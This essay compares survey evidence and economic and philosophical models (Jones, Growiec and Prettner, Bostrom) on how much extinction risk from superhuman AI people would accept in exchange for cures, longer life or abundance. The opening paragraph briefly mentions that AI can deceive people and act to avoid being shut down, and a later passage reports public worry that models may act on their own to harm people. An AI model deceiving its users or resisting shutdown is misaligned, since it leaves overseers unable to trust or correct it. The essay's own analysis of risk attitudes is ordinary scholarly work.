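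Respondents who scored well on a quiz about what AI can already do were more worried. Among high scorers, 79% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48% of low scorers. In both groups, 55% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop it. The institute presents this as evidence that knowing more about AI makes people more cautious. That may be right, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who have heard about those results have probably heard the warnings too, so the quiz partly measures exposure to arguments for worrying about AI.

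Respondents also rated a smaller benefit more highly than a larger one. Before the questions on superhuman AI, they rated reasons to develop "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts. Curing diseases was a good reason according to 83%, which is 25 points more than said the same of ending disease, aging and death as a reason to develop superhuman AI. This gap can't show that people care less about a bigger benefit, because the technologies differ and some people who want cures do not want an end to aging or death. But pollsters should not assume that adding immortality to the offer will raise support.

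### What caution would cost

When a survey forces a choice, people's answers depend on what they have to give up. Three questions that pollsters asked within four days of each other in September 2026 illustrate this fairly clearly.

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked what they prioritise most when it comes to AI, and 76% said safety while 12% said innovation. This was the easiest choice for a cautious person, because the question included no stated loss of innovation. It also came straight after two questions about approval of Donald Trump, the second about his handling of AI policy, which may have influenced the answers. The published results don't name a sponsor.

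Public First conducted a poll for *Politico* online with 2,064 US adults from September 13 to 15. The question included AI's "significant benefits", and respondents favored pausing development over continuing it by only 48% to 31%. The wording still favored a pause. According to The Express Tribune, the pause option included the claim that AI is already "good enough", so people could choose it while feeling that they would keep everything useful they have now. The question did not mention that a pause might delay a cancer drug by ten years and, as reported, did not specify how long the pause would last.

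The poll gave no probability either, but many respondents would have had one in mind because Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was in the news.

Respondents to the same poll were more closely divided over whether to give up national leadership in AI for safety. According to Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% thought it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and paraphrased the question in Chinese, so these figures deserve less confidence than the result on pausing, which several outlets reported in the same way.

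Public First had put a similar choice to Americans two years before, and at that time more of them chose staying at the frontier. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues found that 43% wanted the United States to stay at the technological frontier, while 35% preferred responsible development even if that meant slowing down and letting "other countries like China" take the lead.

| Choice | What caution would cost | Cautious answer | Other answer | Reported by |
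|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation, 2026 | Some innovation, amount not stated | 76% | 12% | *Trump and AI* |
| Pause or continue, 2026 | "Significant benefits", none named | 48% | 31% | The Express Tribune |
| Safer AI or a US lead, 2026 | Falling behind other countries | 43% | 37% | Sputnik |
| Responsible development or the frontier, 2024 | A country like China takes the lead | 35% | 43% | Dupont and colleagues |

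The pattern in the table is consistent with people weighing downsides, but the data don't come from an experiment. The questions differ in several ways, and likely voters differ from adults as a whole. The change between 2024 and 2026 could reflect growing alarm, since the Lowy Institute's figures for Australia moved the same way. It could also come from the wording, because China is a more threatening rival than "other countries". Public First would have to repeat the 2024 wording exactly to separate the two explanations.

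Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, wrote the foreword to the 2024 report. In it, he argues that the United States must stay on the frontier and hopes public support for AI will grow. The question still looks reasonably fair, because both answers have a downside and respondents agreed about equally with the arguments Public First listed for each side.

Most of the published comments from people who chose the frontier are about other countries, particularly China. One of the few to mention medicine came from a woman over 65, who thought AI could lead to new products that save lives. On the other side, a man in his late fifties or early sixties wrote that "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok". Public First chose which comments to print, so they shouldn't be counted as data. Still, they suggest that the benefit people had in mind was security, and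 a poll about winning a race with China is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept to end disease.

Separate ratings hide these trade-offs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Control led by 30 points or more, but people could rate every goal as very important without giving up any of them. When Public First made people choose between safer systems and the American lead, the gap was 6 points.

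The political parties also seem to divide when safety requires giving something up. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, nearly equal shares of Democrats (85.2%) and Republicans (84.2%) saw at least some risk to society from AI. The parties were also fairly close in *Trump and AI*, where safety required no sacrifice and 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put it ahead of innovation. They were further apart on *Politico*'s question about pausing. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters split 44% to 40%.

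Different beliefs about the danger explain only part of that gap. In the same poll, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, yet the lead for a pause was 30 points among Harris voters and 4 among Trump voters. Trump voters may value the benefits more, worry more about China, or be following a president who opposes slowing down. The two groups could perceive similar risks but differ considerably in how much risk they would accept. Testing this would require a paired question with a fixed probability.

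Individual respondents' views on the risk also didn't always match their views on pausing. Across the whole sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk but did not choose to pause. Some of them may have been unsure rather than willing to accept the risk. About a fifth of the sample chose neither pausing nor continuing, and the published totals don't show how many of the 15% were unsure.

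### Slowing down is not refusing

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes the network's September 2026 poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The poll found optimism about scientific advances, along with worry that AI may take jobs and that models may act on their own to harm people. As CBS reports the finding, it does not link any pace of development to a chance of extinction, or a slower pace to any stated loss.

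Both bold and cautious people can favor slowing down AI development, because it may keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger. A majority for slowing down therefore does not show that a majority rejects the gamble. An example with invented numbers uses the standard gamble's scale, from 0 for extinction to 1 for utopia. Suppose that fast development brings utopia soon, with a 10% risk of extinction. Slow development brings it ten years later with a 4% risk, and the wait reduces its value by 2%. Stopping keeps the world as it is.

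- Fast: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- Slow: 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.94
- Stop: 1 minus the person's maximum acceptable risk

Dana would accept up to a 30% risk of extinction for utopia, so stopping is worth 0.70 to her. Eli would accept up to 8%, so stopping is worth 0.92 to him. Both choose to go slow, because with these numbers everyone prefers slow to fast, and only people whose limit is below about 6% would rather stop. On Kruger's ballot, where the risk is 10% and there is no slow option, Dana votes yes and Eli votes no. A poll showing 70% support for slowing down could therefore come from a country where most people have limits like Dana's or one where most have limits like Eli's.

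In a real poll, it is even harder to infer the most risk a respondent would accept, because each respondent makes their own assumptions about the numbers the question leaves out. Some may think that slowing down does nothing for safety but choose it to protect jobs. For someone who will die within ten years without new medicine, and who thinks mainly about their own survival, slow development is worth hardly more than stopping, so fast development may look best despite its risk.

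Support for an outright halt also varies widely between surveys. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. A year later, 48% chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll, and 30% of Quinnipiac University's respondents wanted companies to stop until someone can evaluate safety. Given the warnings of September 2026, the difference more likely comes from the other options offered than from people becoming calmer. The institute asked people to support or oppose each approach separately, so they could support more than one. Since 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, at least 37% must have supported both that and a pause.

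Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both of these opposing approaches. People who agree with one proposal after another aren't weighing them against each other, which is a good reason to make respondents choose.

### Never, or not until it is safe

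The institute did ask one question that made people choose among approaches to superhuman AI, though it gave no probability of extinction. About 30% said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. The other options included ordinary commercial development and going as fast as possible.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that a combined 64% think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never exist. The sum is correct, but it joins people who want the technology once it is safe with people who don't want it at all, and a study of acceptable risk needs to separate those groups. The summary also describes the 5% who favour going as quickly as possible as the only supporters of the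 status quo, although another 11% or so chose development through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo just as well. The institute clearly has a stake in the result, since its conclusion accuses many AI companies of hampering efforts at meaningful guardrails.

Waiting for confirmation offers the whole benefit without the danger, and its only drawback is a delay of unknown length. Even somebody who would accept a 20% risk of extinction for utopia should prefer to wait, as long as the wait is not too long. The 34% who chose this answer may therefore include people who would take the gamble if waiting were not an option. Whether it is possible to get the benefit without the danger is one of the main disagreements among AI researchers. On Kruger's ballot, which has no option to wait, these respondents' votes would depend partly on whether they thought a no was final.

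The 30% who said never are harder to interpret. Some may object to the risk, believing that no one could ever confirm the safety of a mind so much more capable than ours. Others may not want superhuman AI even if it were perfectly safe, because it would take over human decisions or make human work pointless. Only the second group would have a negative constant *a*, and asking "What if it were certain to be safe?" would have identified them.

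## How much risk a benefit could justify in theory

Economists and philosophers have calculated how high a risk of extinction AI's benefits could justify, and their results range from almost zero to almost 100%. These numbers come from assumptions about how much people value money, years of life and future generations, not from surveys. Researchers who survey people with a question that pairs the risk with a benefit can therefore ask which assumptions would produce the answers they get.

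### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built two models of the trade-off. In the first, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

To weigh the risk of extinction against the gain in consumption, Jones needs a dollar value for life. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing every future year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the society should switch the AI on. But as people grow richer, extra money matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more years' consumption. Once it is worth ten, the cost equals the gain, and beyond that the society should switch the AI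 off.

How soon that happens depends on *relative risk aversion* (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person grows richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar loses half its value if γ is 1 and three quarters if γ is 2. With γ = 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

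The result also depends heavily on the risk of extinction. If the AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction each year, the loss starts at 12% and exceeds the gain from the first day, so the society should never switch it on, even with γ = 1. Jones made up both the 1% and the 2% for illustration, and nobody knows the true figure well enough to choose between them.

The first model also assumes that the economy does not grow without AI. In the commentary *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) added ordinary growth of 2% a year and found that, with γ just above 1, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15.

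### A worked example

Jones's second model is closer to a yes/no vote. Society decides once whether to take a gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently speeds up growth. The following illustration simplifies the model to a single person.

Today's consumption is set to 1, and a year of life at that level is worth six years' consumption. The person discounts future years at 2% a year, 1% for the chance of dying that year and 1% for impatience. Growth is 2% a year without AI and 10% with it.

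With γ = 1, the value of a year is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. Growth at rate *g* adds *g* to that value every year, and the discounted total is 6 / 0.02 + *g* / 0.02².

- Without AI: 300 + 50 = 350
- With AI, if it goes well: 300 + 250 = 550

If the extinction risk is *x*, the gamble is worth (1 − *x*) × 550. The person is indifferent when this equals 350, which makes *x* about 36%.

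With γ = 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1 / consumption, which again gives 6 today. The discounted total is 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + *g*).

- Without AI: 350 − 25 = 325
- With AI, if it goes well: 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

The same growth now justifies a risk of only 1 − 325 / 341.7, or about 5%.

If AI also halves the chance of dying each year, from 1% to 0.5%, the discount rate falls to 1.5% and success is worth 7 / 0.015 − 1 / 0.115 = 458. The acceptable risk then rises to 1 − 325 / 458, or about 29%.

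Jones's own results are almost the same, and they include an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones said that halving mortality would raise the justifiable extinction risk from 4% to 25% or more.

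### Why longer life moves the answer more than wealth

With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 6 at today's average consumption, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and no more than 7 however high it goes. A person with average consumption already has six sevenths of the maximum, so they shouldn't risk much for the rest.

Extra years have no such ceiling in the model, because each one adds nearly 7 to the total. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being in the same units, because both change the number of years people live. In the worked example, halving mortality with no extra growth would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, five times the risk justified by raising growth from 2% to 10%.

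Halving the death rate is a large change, though. With a constant 1% chance of dying each year, people live 100 years on average, and halving that chance raises the average to 200. An AI that cured one common cancer would extend lifespans far less.

People with less money have more to gain from growth. With γ = 2, somebody who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 10% for the faster growth alone, and somebody who consumes twice the average would accept up to about 2.4%. Rich and poor survey respondents should therefore have different limits, even if they all have the same γ.

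The model also gives an acceptable risk for Kruger's utopia. If nobody dies unwillingly, the discount for mortality disappears and only the 1% for impatience remains. With practically unlimited wealth and γ = 2, success is worth 7 / 0.01 = 700, and the acceptable risk is 1 − 325 / 700, or about 54%. With γ = 3 it is still 51%. Both are far above Kruger's 10%, so somebody whose values matched the model would vote yes.

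An ordinary dislike of risking money therefore doesn't explain a no vote. Voters may instead disbelieve the odds, refuse to gamble with humanity at all, or be unsure that they want the utopia. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that models which count only consumption, utility or survival leave much of what makes a good life unspecified.

### Tolerance above and below γ = 1

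Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much risk a benevolent planner would accept on humanity's behalf. Their planner can keep ordinary growth of 1.75% a year or let AI take over the economy. If the AI's goals match people's, growth could reach 30%, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept these risks:

| γ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
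|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028%, but its own table shows that this should be 0.28%.

The sharp change comes just above 1 because the value of consumption has no upper limit when γ is 1 or less. When γ is 0.7, growth of 30% raises the value of each year faster than discounting reduces it, so the total is infinite and any chance of reaching it outweighs extinction. Jones likewise found that a γ of 1 or less would justify any risk below 100% in exchange for instant infinite wealth, and called that result unappealing. Most estimates of γ from people's financial behaviour are above 1.

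The tiny acceptable risks at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 deserve much less weight than the general pattern. Jones set the value of a year of life at six years' consumption for every γ. Growiec and Prettner instead measured consumption against the level at which people die, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 years' consumption at γ = 2. With Jones's six years and the rest of their numbers unchanged, the acceptable risks would be roughly 16% and 8%. Tolerance still falls as γ rises, but most of the drop to nearly zero comes from valuing life implausibly highly.

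They also considered an AI that serves people well for a time and then certainly kills them all. With the same growth and discount rate, a planner with γ = 1 would accept this if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover, while one with γ = 1.5 would require at least 196 years. The 42-year result is so alarming that it seems like a reason to distrust the assumptions, including a discount rate that values a life fifty years from now at less than a quarter of a life today.

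Economists estimate γ from choices such as how much people save and how they handle financial risk, and nobody knows whether it also describes how people feel about the end of humanity. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this deeper problem, which also affects Jones's analysis. A survey that varied both the extinction risk and the amount of wealth could estimate a separate γ for this choice. In the worked example, people who would accept a 10% extinction risk for faster growth alone behave as if γ were about 1.5, and people who would accept 1% behave as if it were about 4.

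### Bostrom's argument from life expectancy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make human extinction a subject of research, sets money aside and counts years of life. The simplest argument in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has five premises:

1. Only the interests of people alive today count.
2. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. Life expectancy worldwide is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
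3. If superintelligence goes well, medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people live another 1,400 years on average.
4. Each year of life is worth the same, so 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40.
5. The choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it.

If launching the AI kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. This is more than the 40 years they could expect without the launch whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be about 33%.

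The arithmetic is right, but it shows only which choice gives people more years on average. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison that critics of the race to build it often make. A roulette player who puts the gun down goes home healthy, but a patient with advanced heart disease who refuses surgery will probably die of the disease. Surgery concentrates the danger in one day but may bring many good years. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it either, since 170,000 of them die every day and everyone alive now will die eventually.

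The surgery comparison fits an 80-year-old with cancer very well but fits humanity badly, because the species doesn't have a fatal disease. Children replace the people who die, and developing AI could end that too. Whether surgery or Russian roulette is the better comparison therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

### Whether centuries of life add up

Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent between accepting and refusing. The paper therefore adds models in which later years count for less, either because people discount the future or because each additional year matters less to someone who already has many.

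Discounting at 3% a year lowers the highest justifiable risk in the simple go-or-no-go choice from 97% to 44%. The 40 expected years are then worth 1 / (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years today, and the 1,400 are worth only about 33. If life after success is also twice as good, the highest justifiable risk rises to 72%.

Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate in health economics, to account for the declining value of extra years. This number can't be compared with Jones's γ because it applies to years of healthy life, while γ applies to money. With a curvature of 0.26, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times, and without discounting the limit falls only to 93%. But researchers estimated such curvatures from choices about ordinary lifespans. Nobody has experience of living for centuries, and 0.26 may be far too low for lives that long.

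A stronger version of the objection is that a life can be full after about seventy good years. Bostrom replies that people say this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, and that healthy people with friends and plans would want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

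That is good evidence that very old people still value another year, but not that they would risk death to gain centuries of life, and it may even suggest they wouldn't. On the standard gamble's scale, someone who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health rates their present health at 0.92 or higher, and so should accept at most about an 8% risk of death for the same benefit.

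Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that most people's values resemble these models. He guesses that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept to live to 1,000, would react with disbelief rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. The next section looks at what survey respondents say they want.

### Whether the benefits would arrive

Bostrom's 97% assumes that superintelligence brings extreme longevity whenever it doesn't kill everyone. It might instead be harmless but extend lives less than hoped, or a small group might keep the longevity treatments for themselves.

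Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with the 40 they already expect. Success is then worth 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 expected years, and the break-even risk is still 77%. If the chance is 1%, success is worth about 54 years and the break-even risk drops to 25%. The justifiable risk falls slowly because the possible gain is so large, as long as every year counts equally. With a 3% discount rate, a 10% chance of the long life would justify a risk of only about 7%.

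Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because it assumes no reduction in the accidents and other causes that kill healthy young adults. But the figure leaves out the possibility that AI could make life much worse without ending it. If some failures left people alive but so miserable that their lives were worse than death, the acceptable risk of failure would be lower.

### What waiting would cost

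The fifth premise matters more than it first seems to, because in reality a society that declines to launch superintelligence today could launch it later, after more research has made it safer. Most of Bostrom's paper is about this choice, and allowing for delay gives far more cautious results than the 97%.

In the basic model, each year of waiting means that 2.5% of the people who might have gained from superintelligence die before it launches, while safety research cuts the remaining extinction risk by some fraction, say 5%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. The deaths during that year offset only about half of that gain, because the people who died had just a 50% chance of surviving a launch. Waiting is worth it until the two effects balance, after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32%.

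In Bostrom's model, the best delay before launch is usually shorter than ten years. When the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch at once. Safety progress also favours a short wait if it is very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long waits make sense when the risk starts very high and falls steadily but not quickly. If the risk starts extremely high and hardly falls at all, the best choice is never to launch.

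The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. Most people alive today are decades away from the ages at which death becomes common, so far fewer of them would lose their chance at the benefits during a ten-year delay than the model assumes. As a rough correction, suppose that 1.2% of today's population would be dying each year by the time of a launch. The best choice under the same calculation is then to wait about twenty years, until the risk is around 18%.

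Medicine could also improve without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would change the result. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a launch in fifty years could be sensible, because no more people would die during the whole wait than now die in ten years. Bostrom explores cases like this but doesn't estimate how likely they are. For a 30-year-old who might live to see such treatments without superintelligence, that probability may matter as much as the risk from AI.

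In the more detailed models, safety research goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. It is often best to pause there for a few months or years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry before that point depends heavily on the late burst of progress. If a dangerous system could behave well during testing, researchers might learn much less from it than in the models, and by hurrying they would have given up safer years before it was built.

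Bostrom also warns that a pause could go badly in practice, for example by driving development into secret projects or becoming a permanent ban. Those dangers are plausible and matter for choosing a policy, but they don't determine how much risk somebody would accept.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom leaves future generations out of all his figures, which he states openly, and defers a study that includes them to later work. Haggstrom finds this hard to excuse because Bostrom's earlier papers stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. Haggstrom also objects that the paper ignores consent, which a later section discusses.

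*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains why people find it natural to count only those who exist. If a couple decides not to have a child, nobody seems to be worse off. Yet the child's life could have contained the same joy, love and achievement that make other lives worth living. Thornley concludes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that views which also count possible people are better on balance. Philosophers still disagree, and respondents can care whether humanity continues without settling the question.

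Bostrom allows for people's love of others. Grandparents may want a slower launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren may want a faster one for the sake of their grandparents, so he expects the two to roughly cancel out. That may be true among people alive today, but it doesn't cover the wish that humanity still exist in a thousand years, which favors a slower launch and has no opposing wish to offset it.

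Including future people greatly changes the delay calculation. The main reason not to wait is then the chance that something else, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, ends humanity first. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.1% a year, and that safety research again cuts the AI risk by 5% a year from a starting level of 50%. Waiting remains worthwhile for more than sixty years, until the AI risk falls to about 2%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the same two dangers and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who want to survive should accept more.

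Giving future generations more weight can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. Jones tested this by lowering the discount rate. With γ = 2 and infinite wealth, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too and the population would grow faster. In a simpler version, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so twice as many are alive at any time. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would accept up to a 50% risk for that.

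Both of Jones's results compare developing AI now with never developing it. Someone who cares about distant generations loses almost nothing if the longer lives begin fifty years later, so they should strongly prefer to wait if waiting makes AI safer.

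## Cures, longer life and abundance: does acceptance grow with the benefit?

Models of the trade-off assume that people want the benefits superintelligence might bring, and most imply that larger benefits justify more risk. Pollsters have asked fairly often whether people want the benefits, but almost always without mentioning any danger. Almost no one has tested whether larger benefits make people accept more risk from AI, so the closest evidence comes from research on everyday hazards and a German survey about more ordinary uses of AI.

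### Do people want the utopia?

In early 2025, an amateur pollster from the San Francisco Bay Area began paying a commercial polling service to ask American adults unusual questions. The questions about benefits did not involve any risk of extinction. When asked about living forever in perfect health and youth, 66% said they would choose it, 14% said they would not and 20% were unsure. Respondents could assume that they were free to change their minds later. The pollster had wanted to say that they could die whenever they liked, but the polling service objected.

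People who explained their doubts mostly mentioned overpopulation and inequality, so the pollster ran a version in which both problems had been solved. The answers hardly changed. The pollster guessed that the stated worries reflected a more general unease, but people may have been choosing only for themselves, and one more person living forever would barely affect overpopulation.

Abundance was less popular than immortality. Only 51% thought the world would be better if everyone could live well while working on whatever they liked, as much as they liked, with robots doing the rest of the work, and 25% were opposed. The pollster suspected that the robots had reminded people of job losses, so a second version had goods appear by magic without making anyone worse off. Support fell to 38%, with 34% opposed. A third version gave everyone ten times their current income after inflation, and 39%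 were in favor, 19% were against and 42% took neither side.

People can also want something for themselves without wanting society to pursue it. Only 35% thought that greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, about half the share who would choose to live forever. 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, while 75% called it a bad one. The pollster's account doesn't suggest that this question offered any cure in return, so the 6% can't be read as support for Kruger's gamble.

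These results are suggestive at best. Each question went to 200 to 500 people, so the margin of error is roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. The pollster weighted the answers to match the census, but the polling company's terms of service barred the pollster from naming it, so nobody else can check how it recruits people. It is also unclear whether the company assigned the wordings at random. The 13-point drop from robots to magic is larger than chance would usually produce, but differences between the samples could explain some of it.

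### Long life and good health

Other surveys have found much less interest in living longer, largely because people imagine spending the extra years in a nursing home. In 2013, for *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they would want treatments that slowed aging and let people live to at least 120. While 56% said no, 68% thought most other people would say yes. Medical News Today reported that the median ideal lifespan was 90 years, about 11 years above life expectancy at the time.

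Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested whether a guarantee of health would change such answers. They asked 1,000 people whether they would want to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely if only their mind, only their body, or both stayed young. When only one stayed young, 65% chose 85. When both did, 80% chose 120 or more, and 42% of the whole sample chose to live indefinitely.

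The effect was smaller when the authors repeated the study with 1,500 people on Google Surveys, where 74% wanted to reach 120 with guaranteed health and 57% without the guarantee. The first study made the contrast very obvious, because the same people answered under all three conditions and two of them involved some kind of decay. The 17-point gap in the second study is probably a better estimate of how much a guarantee of health raises acceptance compared with a neutral question. The authors, whose affiliations include the Health Extension Foundation, wanted more public money for research on aging, but they published their data.

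A guarantee of health doesn't make people everywhere want a much longer life. In *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,003 adults in Singapore door to door and asked how long they would want to live if they could keep optimal physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose between 60 and 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120.

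| Survey | Health in the extra years | Would want a very long life |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US | Not guaranteed | 38% would want treatments to reach at least 120 |
| Donner and colleagues, first survey | Only mind or only body stays young | 35% to 120 or more |
| Donner and colleagues, first survey | Mind and body stay young | 80% to 120 or more |
| Donner and colleagues, Google survey | Not guaranteed | 57% to 120 or more |
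| Donner and colleagues, Google survey | Guaranteed | 74% to 120 or more |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, Singapore | Optimal health forever | 8% beyond 120 |

The answer options differ slightly, as the 8% in Singapore excludes anyone who wanted exactly 120 years. That can't explain the whole gap, since at most 35% there wanted more than 90 years. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest a cultural difference, citing earlier work in which Western respondents wanted longer lives than respondents in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The wording may also matter, because "optimal health" at 100 could mean the health of a very fit old person, whereas Donner and colleagues promised youth.

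Many people outside Asia also want relatively short lives. *To Live or Die* cites a study of 715 students in Austria, Norway, Poland and Russia, of whom only 26% wanted to reach 100. *How Long Would You Like to Live?* describes a 2018 Japanese survey in which the average desired lifespan was 77, below the life expectancy of both men and women. People who wanted shorter lives tended to worry about illness, money and isolation in old age.

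Kruger's wording addresses most of these concerns, because respondents don't have to picture decades of frailty or an endless life they cannot leave. A pollster who offered only "much longer lives" would test a considerably less attractive benefit.

Even people who want a long life may not accept much to get it. In Singapore, how long people wanted to live was unrelated to their willingness to take medicines for "health optimization". People who worried about chronic disease or believed the medicines worked were more willing to take them, while those who perceived health risks were less willing. This is a weak test because the description of the medicines did not promise extra years, but it does show that researchers can't infer acceptance of a treatment from desire for the benefits it might eventually bring.

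### Starr's cube law

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society reaches an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial, error and correction. If so, researchers can learn what risks people accept from accident records, without asking anyone. Starr concluded that accepted risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as deadly and still be acceptable.

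The evidence that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit was thin. Part of it came from mining, where more dangerous jobs paid more. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, pointed out that most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. After they subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay, risk rose roughly linearly with the remainder.

Otway and Cohen also refitted Starr's data on whole activities. For risks that people choose, such as dangerous sports, the best fit had acceptable risk rising with the benefit to the power of 1.8, so doubling the benefit would multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5. For risks imposed on people, the power was about 6, which would multiply it by about 64. The curve for imposed risks rested on only three usable points. One was electricity, whose benefit Starr put at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen showed that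 another reasonable method gave $100. They concluded that no simple mathematical law of this kind was likely to exist.

A cube law couldn't hold for extinction risk, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Someone who accepted a 10% risk for one benefit would have to accept 80% for a benefit twice as large and 270% for one three times as large.

### Asking people directly

Accident records show what people have put up with, which may be quite different from what they find acceptable. According to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, doubts about Starr's assumptions led Fischhoff and four colleagues to give a questionnaire in 1978 to 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. This is the study of thirty activities and technologies that Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated.

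The researchers calculated an activity's acceptable risk by dividing its perceived risk by how many times safer people wanted it to be. In the later study, people rated the risk of motor vehicles at 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable risk was 50 / 7.9, or 6.3.

In the 1978 sample, acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, as Starr had claimed, but only loosely. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among people who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the differences in acceptable risk between activities.

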